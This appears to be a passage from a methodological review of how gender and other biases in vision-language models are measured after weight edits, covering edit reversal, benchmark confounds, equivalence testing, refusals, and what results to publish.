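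All of these CLIP models were unedited. No study of the VLM weight edits described above appears to have fine-tuned, merged or quantised the edited model and then measured its bias again. This is a serious gap, because the main advantage of a weight edit is that it lasts in a released copy of the model.

### How a removed bias can come back

Basic arithmetic shows why a stored projection may not last. Suppose an edit removes direction u from a matrix W, so that the new matrix W′ satisfies uᵀW′ = 0. Further training adds a change ΔW:

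uᵀ(W′ + ΔW) = uᵀΔW

Ordinary training does not constrain uᵀW′ to stay at zero, so the model can learn to write along u again. Adding someone else's LoRA adapter could have the same effect. Merging the edited matrix W′ with the original W by averaging them restores exactly half of what the edit removed, because uᵀ(W′ + W)/2 = uᵀW/2.

Quantisation, which rounds weights to save memory, can also restore a small component along u. If u is (0.6, 0.8), an edited column (0.8, −0.6) has no component along it. Rounding the column's entries to the nearest half gives (1, −0.5), which has a component of 0.2 along u. Real quantisation is much finer, so the effect would normally be smaller.

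The bias can also return through parts of the model that the edit didn't change. GGSS changes the visual tokens, but a misleading word such as "woman" in the question enters the language model as text, which GGSS doesn't edit. In CLIP, An and colleagues found that debiasing one encoder removes only part of the bias, and that the effect of debiasing both isn't the sum of the separate effects.

Proxies such as scrubs or jewellery are another route, because an edit based on cropped faces gives a VLM no reason to ignore them.

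Finally, an edit may work only on the kind of prompt that its developers used. Lan and colleagues' own method depends on the prompt by design, because it switches on a debiasing adapter only when the input is similar enough to a stored list of stereotypes (a cosine similarity of at least 0.60). This protects unrelated tasks, but an unusually worded question about hiring could fall below the threshold and go to the original, biased model. A weight edit has no such switch, but its effect can also depend on the prompt if new wording produces activations that the edit hardly affects.

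### A test grid

Each row of this grid changes one thing and needs four bias scores, for the original and edited models under both conditions.

| Change | First condition | Second condition | Additional check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | The prompt used to design the edit | Paraphrases, shuffled answers, other languages, misleading text | Accuracy when the picture settles the answer |
| Format | Multiple choice | Free description or image search | Share of unusable answers |
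| Task | Naming an occupation | Recommending someone for a job | Recognition of gender and race |
| Pictures | Cropped faces | Full-body photographs from another collection | Results for each setting |
| Further training | The model as released | The model after fine-tuning, merging or quantisation | The original model after the same treatment |

Suppose researchers fill in the last row for a gender edit, using the nurse-doctor gap as the score. They fine-tune the original and edited models on the same data and get these invented results:

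| Stage | Original model | Edited model | Reduction due to the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.40 | 0.10 | 75% |
| After fine-tuning | 0.30 | 0.28 | 7% |

After fine-tuning, the edited model's bias is 0.28 and the original model's is 0.30, so hardly any of the edit's benefit remains. Comparing 0.28 with the initial 0.40 would credit the edit with a 30% reduction, though fine-tuning alone accounts for most of that drop. The researchers would need to repeat the fine-tuning with several random seeds, because a difference of 0.02 could be due to chance.

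## How can a test report success while bias remains?

Further training can undo an edit that worked. An edit that never worked can also look successful, because a bias score depends on the test pictures, the statistics, and how researchers choose and summarise their results.

### Gender comes with scenery

A test that compares photographs of men with photographs of women also compares everything else that differs between the photographs. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to guess a person's gender in four sets of real photographs (COCO-gender, FACET, MIAP and PHASE). Classifiers given only a list of the objects in the picture were right 71 to 81% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Those given only the background, with the person blacked out, were right 58 to 66% of the time. So if a model labels more men than women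 as potential salespeople, it may be responding to gender or to the offices behind the men.

The researchers then changed one feature at a time and repeated the bias test. They blacked out 10, 20 or 30% of the objects at random, blurred everything except the person, or shifted the colours or the brightness. When people judged gender in a sample of the most heavily altered pictures, their answers matched the original label at least 99.5% of the time.

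For six generative VLMs, the bias score was the gap between men and women in "yes" answers about traits, skills and occupations. For three versions of CLIP and two other dual-encoder models, it was MaxSkew. The researchers reported the relative change:

shift = |score on altered pictures − score on original pictures| / |score on original pictures|

Even the mildest changes shifted scores by up to 175% in the generative VLMs and 43% in the dual-encoder models, and stronger changes shifted them by up to 203% and 51%. Typical shifts were much smaller. For example, blacking out 10% of the objects shifted the score by about 20% on average in LLaVA-OneVision-7B and 17% in CLIP ViT-B/32.

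The largest percentage changes come from small gaps. The 175% shift occurred in mPLUG-Owl3-7B on COCO-gender, where a light blur widened the gap from 0.9 to 2.5 percentage points. When someone checks an edit, a model can therefore look almost neutral on one set of photographs and much less so once the scenery changes. The models' ranking can change too. Among the five models with a measurable gap on FACET, Qwen2-VL-7B had the smallest, at 0.65 points, but with 20% of the objects blacked out it had the second largest, at 1.20 points.

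### What masking can't settle

Hirota and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks measure responses to these features rather than actual gender bias. Their experiment shows only that the score depends on the scenery. It does not show whether the original score or the new one is more accurate.

Black patches and heavy blur are also unusual in photographs, so they may change a model's answers for reasons unrelated to gender. Small changes in brightness hardly affected most scores, which suggests that not every alteration matters, but they are a weak control because they alter an image much less than a black patch does. Blacking out random areas of the same size would be a better control. Masking also can't fully separate gender from objects, since a necktie is both an object and part of how someone presents their gender. The generative VLMs had only seven or eight billion weights, and larger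 ones may respond differently.

Better photographs would solve only part of the problem. Nobody can label and balance every feature of a picture, and synthetic pictures add the biases of the image generator. Girrbach and colleagues cropped some of their photographs to the person and discarded those with clues about occupation. This reduces the influence of scenery but removes context that a model would have in ordinary use.

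Hirota and colleagues therefore recommend publishing each bias score together with its average shift. In their example, a model with a gap of 0.05 and a shift of 10% is "more reliably unbiased" than one with a gap of 0.03 and a shift of 50%. This is doubtful. A 50% shift would take the second model's gap to 0.015 or 0.045, while a 10% shift would leave the first model's gap between 0.045 and 0.055. They also suggest a combined score:

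combined score = bias × (1 + α × shift)

With α = 1, the first model scores 0.055 and the second 0.045, so the second looks better. The first model scores better only if α is greater than 2.

Relative shifts can also make a good edit look unstable. Suppose an edit reduces the gap from 0.04 to 0.004, and blurring changes the gap by 0.004 both before and after the edit. The relative shift then rises from 10% to 100%.

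It is safer to publish the actual gaps for the original and edited models on both the original and altered pictures. If an edit cuts the gap from 0.04 to 0.01 on the original photographs but only from 0.04 to 0.035 on those with blurred backgrounds, most of its benefit depends on the background.

### "No significant difference" is not "no difference"

Girrbach and colleagues count a trait as biased only if the difference between men and women is significant at p < 0.001. Each of their five image sets has 1,000 pictures and is balanced by gender, so each group has about 500.

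Suppose an edited model's average probability of "yes" is 0.03 higher for men, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. With 500 pictures per group,

t = 0.03 / √(0.2²/500 + 0.2²/500) = 0.03/0.0126 = 2.4

This t value is below the threshold of about 3.3, so the trait counts as unbiased. With 5,000 pictures per group, the same gap gives t = 7.5, and the trait counts as biased.

If the true gap were 0.03 for all 20 traits, a test with 500 pictures per group would have about an 18% chance of detecting each gap. It would typically find bias in only three or four traits, so the edit would look very successful even though all 20 were still biased.

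The problem is worse for small groups. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), which compares a medical system's error rates between groups, uses significance tests only as a first screen, partly because a meaningful difference in a small group may not reach significance.

### Testing whether a gap is small enough

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof by requiring evidence that any difference is small. It comes from drug regulation, where a company may have to show that two medicines work alike, and failing to detect a difference isn't enough. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) adapts it to audits of prices set by algorithms. The auditor decides how large a gap is tolerable, then checks whether the data rule out a larger one. The verdict is "pass", "fail" or "insufficient information".

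The method uses two one-sided tests. One asks whether the gap is above the lower limit, and the other asks whether it is below the upper limit. If each test uses a 5% error rate, both succeed exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the limits:

interval = observed gap ± 1.645 × √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

The table applies this to the example, with a tolerance of ±0.02. An edit fails if the whole interval lies outside these limits.

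| Pictures per group | Observed gap | 90% confidence interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.01 | −0.011 to 0.031 | Insufficient information |
| 500 | 0.03 | 0.009 to 0.051 | Insufficient information |
| 5,000 | 0.01 | 0.003 to 0.017 | Pass |
| 5,000 | 0.03 | 0.023 to 0.037 | Fail |

The edit in the third row passes even though its gap differs significantly from zero at the usual 5% level. With 500 pictures per group, no edit could pass, because even an observed gap of zero has an interval of −0.021 to 0.021. An edit with an observed gap of 0.01 would need about 2,200 pictures per group to pass.

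Researchers have to choose the tolerance based on how the model will be used, because statistics can't determine it. A gap of 0.02 might be harmless in a photo album and unacceptable in a hiring tool that screens a million people. Researchers must set the tolerance before they see the results. Otherwise, they could choose one wide enough for any edit to pass.

*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) also uses a tolerance, but its formal test treats the gap as acceptable until the data show otherwise. The test certifies a violation only if the lower confidence bound exceeds the tolerance, which protects developers from false accusations. For early warnings, the paper offers more sensitive tests that raise more false alarms near the tolerance. The absence of a certified violation doesn't show that an edit works. The formal test would not certify a violation for either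 of the table's two edits tested on 500 pictures per group.

### Equality by making everyone worse

A gap can also close because the model gets worse for everyone. To rule this out, researchers can require that

error of the edited model for group a ≤ error of the baseline for group a, for every group a

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) used this condition to compare 13 ways of reducing bias on seven image datasets. Six of the datasets involve people or medical images, and the seventh shows birds against different backgrounds. The baseline was ordinary training with carefully tuned settings. These experiments used ResNet-18, a small image classifier, so they test the principle rather than edits to VLMs.

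The table adds up the test results for all 90 combinations of method and dataset (one method couldn't handle one dataset). "Better-off" and "worse-off" refer to the model's accuracy for each group.

| Result compared with ordinary training | Number of combinations |
|---|---|
| Both groups gain | 29 |
| The worse-off group gains and the better-off group loses | 9 |
| Both groups lose | 39 |
| The better-off group gains and the worse-off group loses | 13 |

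The most common result was harm to both groups, though many of the changes were small. Random augmentation, which trains the model on randomly distorted pictures and uses no demographic information, was the only method that helped both groups on all seven datasets. Most methods designed for fairness did not reliably beat the tuned baseline. A fair test of a weight edit should therefore tune the unedited model as carefully as the edited one.

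One method, MCDP, adds a penalty for differences between groups. It was tested on recognising wavy hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. MCDP raised the demographic parity score, which is 100 when men and women receive the label equally often, from 67 to 93. But accuracy fell from 83.8% to 77.1% for the worse-off group and from 90.5% to 84.7% for the better-off one.

Tan and colleagues also tested CLIP ViT-B/16 with and without SFID, which replaces selected coordinates of the model's vectors. On the same task, SFID raised the parity score from 81 to 93 and narrowed the accuracy gap from 16.0 to 13.7 points. But accuracy fell from 67.4% to 66.4% for the worse-off group and from 83.4% to 80.1% for the better-off one. The worse-off group's drop is within the variation between runs, so the safest conclusion is that its accuracy did not improve.

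An inaccurate classifier can still have almost perfect parity. Unmodified CLIP scored 98.9 on parity when classifying whether a face was visible in FACET photographs, but its accuracy was only 33%, worse than guessing. It apparently gave nearly everyone the same answer.

A larger model didn't reliably solve the problem either. The 34-billion-weight version of LLaVA-1.6 was more accurate on average than the 7-billion-weight version (70.8% against 68.2%), but its average gap between groups was also larger (7.3 points against 3.9).

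### Refusals and "unsure"

A model that answers fewer questions has fewer chances to show bias. Suppose a model, asked whether a person can lead a team, says "yes" for 60% of men and 50% of women. An edit makes it choose "unsure" for half of the people, regardless of gender. The "yes" rates fall to 30% and 25%, so the gap halves from ten points to five. Among the people for whom it still answers "yes" or "no", the rates are 60% and 50%, as before.

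Answering "unsure" is a real improvement, because a photograph can't show whether someone can lead. But the edit hasn't weakened the stereotype in the remaining answers. The training loss used by Girrbach and colleagues can also narrow the gap by flattening all the answer probabilities.

Refusals can also leave too little to measure. Tan and colleagues asked VLMs to describe the ethnic background of people in FairFace portraits. LLaVA-1.6 refused 26 to 47% of the requests, depending on its size. The version of Llama 3.2 with 11 billion weights refused 81%, and the version with 90 billion refused 95%. They left these models out of the comparison because too few answers remained. Scoring only the 5% of requests that the larger Llama answered could be misleading, since the people a model agrees to describe may differ from the rest.

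A test that drops refusals will miss differences in how often a model refuses, such as when it describes most men but refuses to describe most women. The test should therefore report each group's refusal and "unsure" rates alongside that group's bias score.

### Averages that cancel

Suppose a model says "yes" ten percentage points more often for men when asked about carpentry, and ten points more often for women when asked about nursing. The gaps average to zero, but the model is biased on both questions.

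Hirota and colleagues' scores for generative VLMs can hide bias because they keep the sign of each gap when averaging over questions, so gaps in opposite directions cancel out. InternVL-2.5-8B's average gap of 0.00 on FACET could mean that the model was unbiased or that it had large gaps that cancelled out. The second explanation is plausible because Girrbach and colleagues found significant gender differences for more than 80% of occupations in three models from the earlier InternVL2 series.

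Averaging the absolute values of the gaps prevents positive and negative gaps from cancelling, but random variation makes even an unbiased model look biased. With 500 pictures per group and a standard deviation of 0.2, chance alone would produce an average absolute gap of about 0.01. Researchers can estimate this baseline by shuffling the gender labels and repeating the calculation. They should also publish the signed gap for each question, because an edit that reverses every stereotype would leave the absolute average unchanged.

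Merging groups can hide opposite biases too. For UTKFace, Tan and colleagues divided people into "white" and "non-white". If an edit helped Black people and harmed Asian people by the same amount, the result for the merged group might not change.

### Choosing the settings that pass

Most edits have adjustable settings, such as their strength, the layer they change and the number of directions they remove. If researchers try many settings and publish the one with the lowest bias score, part of the improvement will be luck.

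Suppose an edit does nothing at any of 100 settings, and each measured gap has a random error of 0.0126, as in the example with 500 pictures per group. If the errors were independent, the best setting would still appear to reduce the gap by about 0.03. Researchers usually test all the settings on the same pictures, so the errors are related and the apparent reduction is smaller.

Tan and colleagues found that improvements measured on the data used to select a model may not carry over to new data. They tested Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains only the last layer of a classifier, on seven datasets. It improved accuracy for both groups on all seven when measured on the validation data used to select the models, but on only two when measured on separate test data.

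Yasser and colleagues took a similar risk by tuning their thresholds on the test pictures. Even separate pictures stop being a fair test if researchers reuse them after each adjustment.

### Whose bias the labels can show

In most of these tests, "gender" means the gender annotators perceived in a photograph, which may differ from how the person identifies. Perceived gender is reasonable for testing whether a model treats people differently because of how they look, but not for testing whether it describes people as they would describe themselves.

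Mistaken labels make groups look more alike. If 5% of the people in each of two equally large groups have the wrong label, a true gap of 0.021 will appear as about 0.019. If the test tolerates gaps of up to 0.02, an edit could then pass when it should fail. The distortion is harder to predict if annotators make more mistakes in some occupations than in others, for instance because they use clothing to guess gender.

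Hirota and colleagues and Girrbach and colleagues both used only two gender categories. FACET includes a non-binary category, but it contains only 55 of the 25,416 pictures for the 42 occupations that Yasser and colleagues studied. Singers have the most, with ten. That was too few for statistical testing, so the gender bias tests compared only men and women.

Ten pictures are too few to support a firm conclusion. If a model recognised seven out of ten non-binary singers, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from about 35% to 93%. If it recognised 35 of all 55 people, the interval would still run from roughly 50% to 75%, and the result would combine many occupations. Publishing these wide intervals is better than giving no result, because readers can then see that nobody has shown the edit to be safe for this group.

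In a small group, a change in one person's result can also look like a trend. When Yasser and colleagues switched off head L23H4, accuracy for the 29 older guards fell by 3.4 percentage points because the model recognised 12 of them instead of 13.

### The minimum report

Researchers who publish an edit need to name the exact model, the weights they changed and the harm they wanted to reduce. They should publish the following results for both the original and edited models where possible.

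| What to publish | False success it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The signed gap for every label, with a confidence interval | Opposite biases that cancel, or a bias that changes direction |
| A tolerance fixed beforehand, with a verdict of pass, fail or insufficient information | A test too small to detect the remaining bias |
| Accuracy for each group | Equality reached by making everyone worse |
| Rates of refusals, "unsure" and unusable answers for each group | A model that only answers less often |
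| Actual gaps after changes to objects and backgrounds | A result that depends on the scenery |
| The number of settings tried, and results on pictures not used to choose them | A lucky choice of settings |
| The same edit applied to random components, and an equally well-tuned baseline | An improvement that any change or extra tuning would produce |
| The source of the labels, the size of each group and the groups left out | Claims about people whom the test barely covered |
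| Results with other prompts and tasks, and after further training | An edit that works only in its original test |
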